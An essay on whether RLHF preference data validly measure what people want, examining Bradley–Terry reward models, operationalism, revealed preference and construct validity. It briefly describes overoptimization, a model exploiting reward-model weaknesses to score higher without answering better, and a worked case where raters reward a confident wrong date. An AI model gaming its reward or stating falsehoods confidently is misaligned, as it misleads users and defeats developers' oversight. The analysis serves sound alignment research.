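# Can AI alignment rely on measures of human preference that nobody has defined?

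## How human preference is measured to train AI, and the argument against relying on it

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to follow instructions or answer truthfully. Post-training tries to instill that tendency. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's responses and developers train the model to produce more of the kind people chose. The goal is usually called *alignment*, which roughly means that an AI system behaves in ways people intend or value.

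*Preference data* are records of which response people chose or how they rated it. They amount to a measurement, because statistics convert people's choices between answers into a number. Psychologists have been producing numbers for intelligence, anxiety and well-being for about a century, and for much of that time they have argued over whether anyone can measure a thing before defining it. Preference data raise the same problem, and it is more serious here because developers train a model to increase the number.

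### From comparisons to a trained model

Before the method was applied to language, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward, which works well when somebody can write the reward down. Nobody had a good formula for a backflip, but people can recognise one, so the researchers showed them pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the simulated robot to maximise it. About an hour of human judgement was enough to teach the robot to backflip.

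Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was first tried on narrower tasks such as summarising. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to handle almost any request from customers. The three steps they used to train the resulting model, InstructGPT, are still the standard outline of RLHF.

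In the first step, a team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A single ranking of nine responses provides 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used rankings for some 33,000 prompts to train a *reward model*, a language model with its last layer removed so that it takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single score instead of predicting words. In the third step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

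The training objective is the reward model's score minus a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from the version produced in the first step. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that without the penalty a model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and score better without answering better. This failure is called overoptimization.

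The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they preferred even those of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where a supplied text contained everything needed for the answer. The drop in made-up facts matters here because it isn't a measure of which answers people prefer.

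### From choices to scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, then

P(A chosen over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾)

If A has a score of 1 and B has a score of 0, the formula gives 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or about 0.73, so people should choose A about 73% of the time. Training starts with the choices people made and adjusts the unknown scores to make those choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice. With scores of 1 and 0, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B.

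Adding 10 to both scores multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e¹⁰, which cancels, so the answer is still 73%. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero falls on the scale. Researchers set it by convention. Christiano and colleagues (2017) call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and set their average to zero, while Ouyang and colleagues put zero at the average score of the contractors' own written answers. Christiano and colleagues compare their scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win, but the ratings alone don't show whether either player is good.

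A high score therefore does not guarantee quality. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair need only be better than the other, and that both may be wrong. And since people compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change any prediction of which response people prefer.

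One point on the scale always stands for the same odds, about 2.7 to 1, so a gap in score reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is in any sense a user would care about. If 95 people in 100 pick the more neatly formatted of two equally correct answers, the fitted gap is 2.9 points. If one of two medical answers contains a dangerous error that is hard to spot, and so only 60 people in 100 pick the other answer, the gap is 0.4 points.

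### What people still compare in 2026

By 2026, human comparison is one of several sources of reward. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers reward correctness directly. For other tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria. A language model usually judges a response against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. Developers also use AI models instead of humans to compare responses. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents this AI feedback as a response to the cost of human annotation, which does not scale.

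Here, a *constitution* is a written statement of the principles a model should follow, and it can guide AI feedback. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives a language model the full constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, along with a prompt and several candidate responses, and asks it to name the single best response by those principles. No person takes part in the comparison, but it still produces the usual record that one response beat the others.

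It is hard to establish how much AI training still relies on human comparisons. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about it. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models, and many new teams skip human data because even a small contract costs about half a million dollars. The companies' own documents confirm the use of human comparisons but not its extent. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks, and describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data, user interactions and data made by vendors, but gives no figure for comparisons.

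The question of what preference data measure still matters, though it applies to fewer cases than it did in 2022. Lambert says in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. They can check whether a program passes its tests without defining human preference. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even when an answer can be checked, developers must still decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style, consistency or length. AI feedback and rubrics don't remove the question either, because somebody still has to decide what "best" means or leave it to the judge.

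### Constructs, proxies and a faulty scale

In psychology, a *construct* is an attribute that a measure is supposed to reflect but that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or helpfulness. The *target* is what the people using the measure care about, and a *proxy* is a quantity they measure or optimise in its place.

For InstructGPT, the target was a model that acts as its users intend, and the constructs were helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The proxy was first the contractors' choices and then, one step further from the target, the reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the gaps between these. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and could misread what a customer wanted. The researchers stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful", because answering required too much guessing about how somebody would use it, and asked about narrower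 categories, such as sexual or violent content. The clearest sign of the gap is that they put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but told the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

A measure's *reliability* is the degree to which it gives the same result when repeated. Its *validity* is, broadly, whether it captures what it is said to capture. Psychologists dispute validity's exact meaning, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable definition for tests of AI: the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is supposed to measure.

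A measure can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kg too high shows the same wrong figure each time the same person steps on it. This error is harmless for tracking change, because a person who goes from 80 kg to 77 kg will see 82 and then 79, and will correctly conclude that they have lost 3 kg. Similarly, a constant error in a reward model's scores cancels out when answers are compared. Errors that vary with what is being measured are harmful, as if the scale added 2 kg for tall people and nothing for short ones. A reward model that gives extra points to long answers has this second kind of error, and training on its scores will push the AI toward longer answers.

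A measure can also fail by measuring a different attribute from the intended one. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues mention the puzzle games on LinkedIn that tell fast players they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. The timing may be accurate to the millisecond, but it measures how quickly someone finishes a sudoku rather than how intelligent they are.

The reliability of preference data is easier to check than its validity. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so the contractors agreed more often than chance would predict. But we can't tell why from the agreement rate alone. They could have agreed this often because they all preferred confident prose or because they could all recognize the more accurate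 response.

### The argument

Nobody needs a theory of weight to catch the faulty scale. Put a 10 kg weight on it and it reads 12. For helpfulness there is no such weight, no response whose true helpfulness everybody already knows. This is the thought behind a short argument against building alignment on preference data:

1. There is no agreed definition of what preference data should measure.
2. A measure of something undefined cannot be shown to be valid.
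3. A measure that cannot be shown to be valid cannot be relied on as a training objective.
4. So alignment cannot rely on preference proxies until a definition is found.

The fourth line follows from the first three, provided that "undefined" in line 2 means "without an agreed definition", the only meaning line 1 supports.

Line 1 has good support. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, argue that "alignment" works like certain political slogans, which everyone can endorse because nothing fixes their meaning. Some researchers use the word to mean fitting AI to people's intentions or goals, and others use it to mean avoiding harm. Those who speak of preferences may mean revealed ones (what people choose), stated ones (what they say they want) or idealised ones (roughly, what they would want if they were well informed and thought it over). These can differ. A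 smoker may buy cigarettes every day but truthfully say they want to quit, and might want it more if they understood the risks better.

Some preference datasets also leave their terms undefined. Kirk and colleagues sort existing datasets by whether they name specific traits and whether they define them. One large collection asked internet users which of two responses was "better" without defining the word. In another, researchers at Anthropic asked for helpful and harmless responses and for the most part deliberately let the crowd workers decide what those terms meant. Leaving a term open can be a sound choice for anyone who wants to record how people differ. Other projects wrote careful definitions, such as OpenAI's lengthy description of what makes a good summary. But these definitions belong to single projects, and Kirk and colleagues' survey documents the lack of a shared one.

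*Measuring what Matters* offers similar evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare language models. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 of them. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so about four in ten benchmarks had a definition that was both stated and widely accepted. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example of a contested term and add that alignment benchmarks often try to measure phenomena of this kind. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the test was valid. These findings support line 1 only indirectly, because a benchmark tests a finished model while preference data help to make one, and alignment accounted for just 8.1% of the sample. The percentages are also less precise than their decimals suggest, because on papers that two reviewers read, agreement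 beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, acknowledges that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal" even under structured instructions. When its researchers mixed conflicting comparisons, the reward models tended to rely on irrelevant features such as text formatting.

Line 2 generalises from the bathroom scale. To show that a measure is valid, one must compare its readings with something, and the argument is that without a definition we cannot say what. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) defends the related claim that questions of validity come logically before questions about how to combine different people's answers, because an answer may not express a preference at all. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human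 Feedback*, trace how RLHF inherited the assumption that any preference can be quantified and measured from older fields, which had rarely settled in theory whether this was so.

Line 3 depends on how training handles errors in the measure. Someone who learns that a scale reads 2 kg high can subtract the difference. A reinforcement learning algorithm has only the score, so it treats a point gained through a flaw in the measure the same as a point gained through a better answer.

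Line 4 is a stronger claim than most critics of RLHF would accept. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* raises doubts about the method but holds that developers can keep using it while work on validity continues. Under line 4, the definition has to come first. Nobody can yet know whether preference data are a correct measure, so nobody is entitled to rely on them for alignment. This does not imply that models trained with RLHF behave badly, since an unverified measure may happen to be right.

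## Operational definitions of preference

According to line 2 of the argument, nobody can show that a measure of something undefined is valid. The quickest reply is that preference does have a definition. On this view, to prefer response A to response B is just to pick A when asked to choose between them. Anyone can apply this definition, and the choice can't mismeasure the preference because the two are the same thing. A definition that identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it is called an *operational definition*, an idea that comes from physics.

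### Length by ruler and by light

The physicist Percy Bridgman won the Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and all the existing gauges broke down along the way. He had to devise new ones and ask how he could know what pressures he had reached. Einstein's work also troubled him. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, until Einstein asked how anyone would tell and found that the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought physicists could have avoided the shock by asking that question sooner.

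Bridgman's remedy was to tie every concept to a procedure. In *The logic of modern physics*, Bridgman (1927) wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". To find the length of a house plot, we lay a rod along it, mark where the rod ends, move it up to the mark and count how many times we do this. For a large stretch of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape and calculates the other distances from the angles between lines of sight, assuming that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. To find the distance to the moon, we time a light signal there and back, and we cannot check the result with a rod.

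Bridgman held that different operations define different concepts, so these three ways of measuring length define three concepts, each of which should strictly have its own name. He called length by rod "tactual" and length by light "optical". He thought physicists could keep the single word for convenience as long as the methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be used, but warned that better instruments might one day show that the numbers differ.

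### Intelligence as what the tests test

A psychologist had already proposed a similar definition. During the First World War, American army psychologists tested recruits and put their average "mental age" at about fourteen, which caused some public alarm. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, objected that an intelligence test isn't like a foot rule, which measures something people have learned to isolate, whether in soldiers or in bricks. The following year, Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* defined intelligence as "what the tests test."

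This line is modest in context, though people often quote it as arrogant. Boring had noticed that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and that children keep roughly the same rank as they grow. He wanted a name for whatever this was. He called his definition narrow, and meant it to serve only "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He also wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, since "intelligence" ordinarily means so much more. One could regret the word "preference" for the same reason, since developers use it for a click by a contractor who may have had no stake in either answer.

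Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens turned the idea into a programme. In two papers of 1935, he called for psychologists to define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations. Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, shows from the archives how much of this came from Boring, including the promise of a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". Stevens held that every operation comes down to a discrimination, that is, to somebody telling two things apart. A fellow student, Douglas McGregor, gave the example of an object that is 10 centimetres long because an observer can detect no difference between it and 10 centimetres of the scale. A preference comparison looks made for this programme: two texts go in, one choice comes out, and anyone can inspect the record. (It does ask for more than discrimination. I can tell two wines apart without liking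 either.)

The most useful argument for the present purpose came from another psychologist, H. M. Johnson, whose 1930 discussion Verhaegh also describes. Fechner's law, one of the oldest in psychology, is

γ = k log(β / b)

where β is the size of a stimulus such as a light or a sound, b is the smallest size that a person can detect, and k is a constant. Psychologists usually took γ to be the intensity of the sensation. Johnson replied that γ is only what we get by carrying out the measurements and the arithmetic. Anyone who claims that it also equals the felt intensity must say how to measure felt intensity separately. If they can't, they are asking whether something undefined equals something defined, and Johnson thought busy people should drop the question.

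The same would apply to a reward model's score. The score summarises choices, and asking whether it also captures how good an answer "really" is would be pointless until somebody supplied another way to measure goodness. Line 2 would then not be an objection to preference data, because there would be nothing further that the data had to measure to be valid.

The practice of defining a variable by how it is measured persisted after the arguments for it had failed. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, describes how psychology students learn to define a variable such as anger by loudness of voice or blood pressure. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that psychologists' special definition of measurement has distracted them from the scientific task of showing that the attribute is a quantity. The Bradley–Terry formula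 will fit scores to almost any collection of choices, so a helpfulness score is no evidence that helpfulness is a quantity.

### A confident wrong answer

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. One response says it opened in 1859. The other suggests 1869, but adds that this may be wrong and the user should check. The canal opened in 1869; digging began in 1859. A rater who doesn't look it up picks the first response because it sounds surer. If 70 raters in 100 do the same, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the wrong answer a lead of about 0.85 points, and training on many such comparisons will teach a model to state dates flatly whether or not they are right.

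A strict operationalist must say that these raters prefer the wrong answer, and that there is nothing more to know about their preference. The operationalist may add that 1859 is false, because historical records show when canals opened. But checking the records is a procedure for finding dates and has no bearing on what the raters prefer.

Suppose we tell the raters the correct date and run the comparison again, and 95 in 100 pick the hesitant answer. Most people would conclude that the raters had always wanted a correct answer and that the earlier comparison had failed to show it. A strict operationalist cannot say this, because on this view changing the procedure changes the concept. We now have perfect measurements of two different things, which we might call uninformed and informed preference. If the trained model goes on to mislead thousands of users about canals, it has still raised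 uninformed preference as intended, and nobody could call the result a failure because that is the only standard available.

In 1972 the philosopher Donald Gillies objected to defining a concept by the method used to measure it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the objection, such a method is automatically valid, so there is no point in asking whether it is. If we define weight as whatever the faulty bathroom scale reads, for example, a 10 kg weight weighs 12 kg. The scale is then always right by definition, but the new definition won't help anyone who needs to know whether a shelf will hold.

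A developer could still say that they don't want a model that gets dates wrong. But then they care about something other than the recorded choices, perhaps accuracy or what users would choose if they knew the facts, and we can ask whether the recorded choices track that. Line 2 applies again, with this new target in place of preference. The operational definition removes the problem only for someone who wants the recorded choices for their own sake. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, wanted more than that, because their goal was a model that does what its users intend.

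### Too many concepts, and too little meaning

Bridgman himself retreated in 1938, admitting that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He also disliked how psychologists had interpreted him. Stevens wanted operations to be public, while Bridgman insisted that a scientist's checking and judging were as private as a toothache. He later complained of having "created a Frankenstein".

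Calling something a preference implies more than a single choice can show. If I prefer one answer to another, you would expect me to be glad to get it and to recommend it to a friend in the same position. When these expectations fail, I may say that I picked the wrong one. That statement makes sense unless we follow a strict operationalist and define preference as the choice itself.

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected in 1966 that if every procedure defines its own concept, the number of concepts becomes "practically unmanageable" and "theoretically endless". For example, a person who goes quiet with rage counts as angry if we define anger by blood pressure, but not if we define it by loudness of voice. In RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues changed their contractors' priorities between training and the final evaluations, so by Bridgman's rule they trained the model on one concept and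 evaluated it on another.

If preference is defined operationally, even the agreement rate between contractors is hard to interpret. *Operationism again*, a reply to a defence of Bridgman, argues that two measurements can be of the same concept only if the concept is somehow separate from the operations, even when the same person uses the same ruler twice. Agreement between contractors is a sign of reliability only if they are all trying to judge the same thing, so the rate can't show reliability if each contractor's choices define a separate concept.

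Hempel also thought that operationalism would make it harder for scientists to revise their methods of measurement. Scientists try to connect a small number of concepts by laws, and they often change how they measure those concepts as the laws accumulate. A researcher who treats a measurement procedure as the definition of a concept has no reason to improve the procedure.

The philosopher Uljana Feest has defended the early operationists by denying that they believed any of this. In Feest's reading, they were "partially and temporarily" specifying how they used a word by naming the evidence they would rely on. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. He never denied that hunger is a feeling, but he needed a way to control it in experiments. Feest gave a later example in an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a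 human activity at heart*. Psychologists found that people could do badly on ordinary tests of recall and still do well on priming tests, which look for the effects of earlier exposure on a later task. They supposed that there was a separate kind of memory, called it implicit memory, and used priming tests to study it before they had a developed concept of it.

This is a sensible way to treat preference data, and close to what Boring had in mind. But it no longer lets us avoid line 2. If a comparison is only a provisional sign of what people prefer, it can be misleading, as it was for the Suez Canal, and we again have to ask whether it is valid. Psychologists came to call this the question of *construct validity*. Feest's reading is a stronger objection to line 4, the claim that alignment must wait for a definition, because Tolman could learn something about hunger without waiting for one.

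### Choice as preference in economics

Economists once explained what people buy by *utility*, roughly the satisfaction people get from goods, but nobody had found a way to measure it. Many came to use only the order in which people rank goods. Paul Samuelson complained in 1938 that even this theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and tried to build a theory from choices alone. His main condition was that choices be consistent. If a shopper buys basket X when they could have afforded basket Y, they should not buy Y on another day when they could still afford X. We can check this from receipts, without asking how anyone feels. Akhabbar (2014) treats this *revealed preference* theory as an operational version of consumer theory, in Bridgman's sense.

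*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) explains that Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1950 that a stronger consistency condition on choices yields everything the older theory of preference had implied about demand. This was a real success for revealed preference theory. Developers who wanted only to predict which response a rater will pick might likewise be content to do without preferences. The bolder claim that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices is more problematic, though some economists and philosophers still defend it.

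Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi in the belief that it is avocado. The choice doesn't show that Sam likes wasabi, and anyone who predicts that Sam will want another spoonful is likely to be wrong. To infer a preference from a choice, we need to know what the person believed. The rater who chose 1859 also acted on a false belief. Sam discovers the mistake immediately, but the rater moves on to the next comparison and may never learn of it, which makes preference data worse evidence than shopping receipts.

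Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Economists are right to want testable theories, he argues, but such theories can still refer to subjective states. The notion does not work in game theory, because a player's best move often depends on how they rank outcomes that only their opponent can choose between, and the player never reveals that ranking by choosing.

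People also make plain errors of reasoning. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* (2008) describes someone who accepts a lower payoff to bet that a coin will land differently from its recent flips. This person is much more likely to believe that the other side is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy, than to enjoy betting on change.

The economist Amartya Sen added commitment to the list in 1977. People sometimes act on principle, knowing that another option would leave them better off. Contractors do something similar when they follow instructions. One who enjoys a chatty, flattering answer may pick the dry one because the guidelines put truthfulness first. The recorded choice is the same as if they had liked the dry answer better, though in this case the developer may be glad they chose it.

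Thoma and other recent defenders reply that economists can use "preference" in a narrow technical sense, which lets them stay out of arguments about psychology. Beck answers that they can stay out of those arguments without reducing preferences to choices. They can treat a preference as whatever inner state plays the right part in producing choices, and leave open what that state is made of. Beck's stronger point is that economists want to use observed choices to predict others, and these predictions can go wrong if they ignore the chooser's beliefs.

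Reward models do little except project in this way. Every choice the raters made in the Suez comparisons fits the hypothesis that people like flat statements, and fits equally well the hypothesis that people like correct dates and take a flat statement as a sign of one. The two hypotheses make different predictions about which answer will please a user who checks the date.

### One word for human choices, reward scores and AI verdicts

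Bridgman's rule is a poor theory of meaning but a good warning. People describe contractors' choices, reward-model scores and AI judges' verdicts all as measurements of preference, but by the rule they are three concepts because they come from three different procedures. We may call them all "preference" only if they agree on the responses where we can apply more than one of them, and even then we should use the word with care for other responses.

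A reward score resembles Bridgman's example of the distance between planes of atoms in a crystal more than it resembles a length measured with a rod. Physicists calculated that distance by putting X-ray measurements into an equation from the wave theory of light. The result was only as good as the theory, though Bridgman was reassured by independent checks, such as the densities of other crystals. A reward score similarly depends on the Bradley–Terry formula and on how the reward model extends old comparisons to new text. Bridgman could find no independent check for the diameter of an electron. Physicists had calculated it from the very equations they needed to test at that scale, which he called a vicious circle. A developer's reasoning is similarly circular if they trust a new response because the reward model scores it highly, and trust the reward model because training has raised its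 scores.

Researchers can check a reward model by keeping some human comparisons out of its training and seeing whether it gives the higher score to the response people chose. But training the language model then moves it toward responses unlike the ones people compared, where there are no human choices to check the scores against. Developers can pay people to compare these new responses, as OpenAI did in its final evaluations of InstructGPT, though the instructions for comparing responses had changed.

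Researchers have checked AI judges by having people compare the same pairs of responses and measuring how often the two agree. This check works only where people can tell which response is better. If a developer uses an AI judge because the work is too long or too technical for any available rater, there may be no reliable human judgments to compare with the AI's.

Even if two measures agree where they overlap, they may be measuring unrelated quantities that happen to give matching numbers over a limited range. Some of Bridgman's critics thought that only a theory could rule this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a less demanding answer, that activities other than measurement can also connect a concept's uses. For example, a student who copies 1859 into an essay and loses a mark for it has learned something about that response that the raters' choices did not record.

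## Nomological networks and definition by laws

A lost mark is only one such connection. Someone who got the answer they wanted will also tend to use it, and won't feel cheated when they learn the facts. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that connections of this kind can together serve as a definition. Both had served on an American Psychological Association committee that had to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it.

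A test is easy to check when there is a *criterion*, an independent measure to compare its scores with. An employer who asks applicants to move blocks about can check whether their scores predict how well they do the job, and if so, the test is useful. Most of the attributes that interest psychologists have no criterion that everyone would accept, and an expert's opinion may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who treats counting the dots in a figure as a sign of compulsive rigidity, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him rigid because the patient, otherwise easygoing, leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. Developers who check contractors' choices against an expert's are in a similar position,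 since the expert's judgement is also only one sign of what makes an answer good.

### From correlations to a construct

Their main example is an imaginary test, X, meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Students' scores on X correlate .50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.) A psychologist who only wants to predict sweating needs to know nothing more. But if the psychologist says that X measures anxiety, there are other possible explanations for the correlation. For example, X might measure academic aspiration, since ambitious students also mind failing.

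The psychologist then finds that scores on X correlate .45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is, .55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and .68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing questionnaire. Average scores are highest among patients diagnosed with an anxiety state, lower in reactive depression, lower again in "normal" people and lowest in psychopathic personality. Students who sweat over psychology also tend to sweat over mathematics. If X measured academic aspiration, we would expect it to correlate with social class, vocational aim and value orientation, but it has almost no correlation with any of them.

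None of these correlations is very high, and any one of them could have another explanation. The Taylor scale, for instance, might share X's faults. The case for X is that the theory of anxiety leads us to expect the correlations that turned up and no others. The psychologist can make this case without defining anxiety.

Cronbach and Meehl base this reasoning on six principles, which in plain words are roughly these:

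1. To make clear what something is, state the laws in which it occurs. The interlocking laws form a *nomological network*, from the Greek word for law.
2. A law may connect two things we can observe, a construct and something we can observe, or two constructs. It may hold without exception or only as a tendency.
3. A construct is scientifically acceptable only if some of the laws in its network involve something observable, even if it takes a long chain of reasoning to get there.
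4. We learn more about a construct by adding laws or by making the existing ones more precise. A new construct has few.
5. An addition to the network is justified if observations confirm what it predicts, or if it lets us predict the same things from fewer laws. When observations don't fit, researchers have some freedom to choose which part of the network to change.
6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct, even if nobody can compare them directly.

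The sixth principle contradicts Bridgman, who held that different operations meant different concepts. Physicists apply the same concept of temperature to the sun and to a gas in a laboratory because their theory connects the two, even though the methods of measuring them don't overlap. Likewise, a contractor's choice and a reward model's score could both be measures of preference. But somebody would have to supply the theory, because the Bradley–Terry formula connects scores only to choices.

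### How much of a score is valid

Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as a matter of degree: how much of the variation in a test's scores comes from the construct. They thought researchers could often put limits on that figure. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Since .40² = .16, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84% can be valid.

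Now suppose the test correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity to solve. Since .60² = .36, we can tentatively say that at least 36% of the variation is valid, though the test and the puzzle may share something irrelevant, such as a need for patience. The valid share seems to lie between 36% and 84%, and further studies would narrow the range.

The upper limit depends on a single statement about creativity, that it is independent of knowledge, which is much less than a definition. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate .50 with the number of headings and bullet points in a response. If what people want is independent of formatting, at most 75% of the variation in scores can reflect what they want. If people do like headings and bullet points, some of the other 25% may also be valid. A partial definition is enough to find faults in a measure, but people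 who dispute that definition will also dispute the faults.

### What becomes of line 2

Cronbach and Meehl would agree with line 2, that nobody can validate a measure of something undefined, if the construct occurred in no laws, because then we couldn't say anything intelligible about it. Anxiety did occur in laws, though it was still a long way from having a definition. Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists would be able to say what anxiety is once they knew all the laws that involve it. Until then, "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is". Psychologists could still gather evidence about anxiety tests, and they would learn more about anxiety by doing so.

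They describe a researcher who begins with a rough notion of intelligence and seven tests. Scores for vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with one another, while those for reaction time, line bisection and sensitivity to touch don't. The researcher decides that intelligence is skill with words. This fits the later finding that people with low scores misread complex directions and fall for bad arguments. Then scores on a block puzzle, which the tester explains entirely in mime, correlate with those on the first four tests, and the researcher has to revise the definition. Each result changes the researcher's idea of intelligence as well as their opinion of the tests.

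So line 2 is too strong. Testing a measure requires links between the construct and things we can observe, and we can have some of those links long before we have a definition. But Cronbach and Meehl attach two conditions, and both are awkward for preference data.

The people who use a construct must accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean open attacks on others and another includes repressed hostility, they can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a test is valid. Kirk and colleagues found a similar disagreement over what "preference" means. If raters reverse their choices after learning the facts, one developer may therefore distrust the original choices and another may not.

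Some of line 1 therefore remains, as a disagreement about which links belong in the network. This is a smaller problem than having no definition, because only the people who rely on a particular measure have to agree. Cronbach and Meehl ask whoever proposes a test to state its network clearly enough for others to accept or reject it. Anyone who rejects it has to validate the test for themselves. A company could do this for its own preference data without waiting for the rest of the field.

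The other condition is that repeated negative results count against the claim. A single negative result can have several explanations. If raters who know the date reverse their verdict on the Suez Canal answers, the first comparison may have been a poor measure of what people want, we may have been wrong to assume that they want accurate dates, or somebody may have run the second comparison badly. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to keep the test and revise the theory, but they must then check the revised theory on new data. Otherwise they could explain away any result.

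Schimmack (2021) admires the 1955 paper but doesn't think it lets psychologists do without definitions. *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that validation needs a clear definition of the construct that is independent of the measure. Otherwise, the test measures "whatever the measure is measuring". The definition doesn't have to be final, because Schimmack also expects researchers to revise their concepts as results come in. The sensible part of the demand is independence, which means we must be able to say something about what people want from a response other than that they pick it.

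### A network for what people want

A first draft of such a network is easy to write. If someone wants response A more than response B, they should choose A whichever response we show first and however we word the question, and they should choose it again on another day. Their choice should predict later ones, such as which answer they use. They should stand by it after learning the facts and thinking it over. Wanting a response should also be distinct from liking flattery, so adding a compliment to a response shouldn't change its score much.

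Few of these links have been measured well enough to count as laws, even though Cronbach and Meehl accept a mere tendency as a law. The nearest thing to evidence is on whether reward scores predict choices. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on 376 pairs of responses to general prompts where people had clearly preferred one response. One model picked the preferred response 74% of the time and the other 60%, when guessing would give 50%. This is a weak statistical law connecting one proposed measure of preference to another. It doesn't show whether either measure predicts what people later do with an answer. That is only a hope for now, but a developer with good usage records could test it.

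Endorsement on reflection is also a hope, and people who equate preference with choice don't think it belongs in the network. The link with flattery is more like a rule that developers set than a discovery about people. Some users may really want compliments, and a measure that ignored this would be wrong about them. Stability and indifference to wording are more basic. If people fail these tests, they may have had no settled preference to measure, so the measurement may not be at fault.

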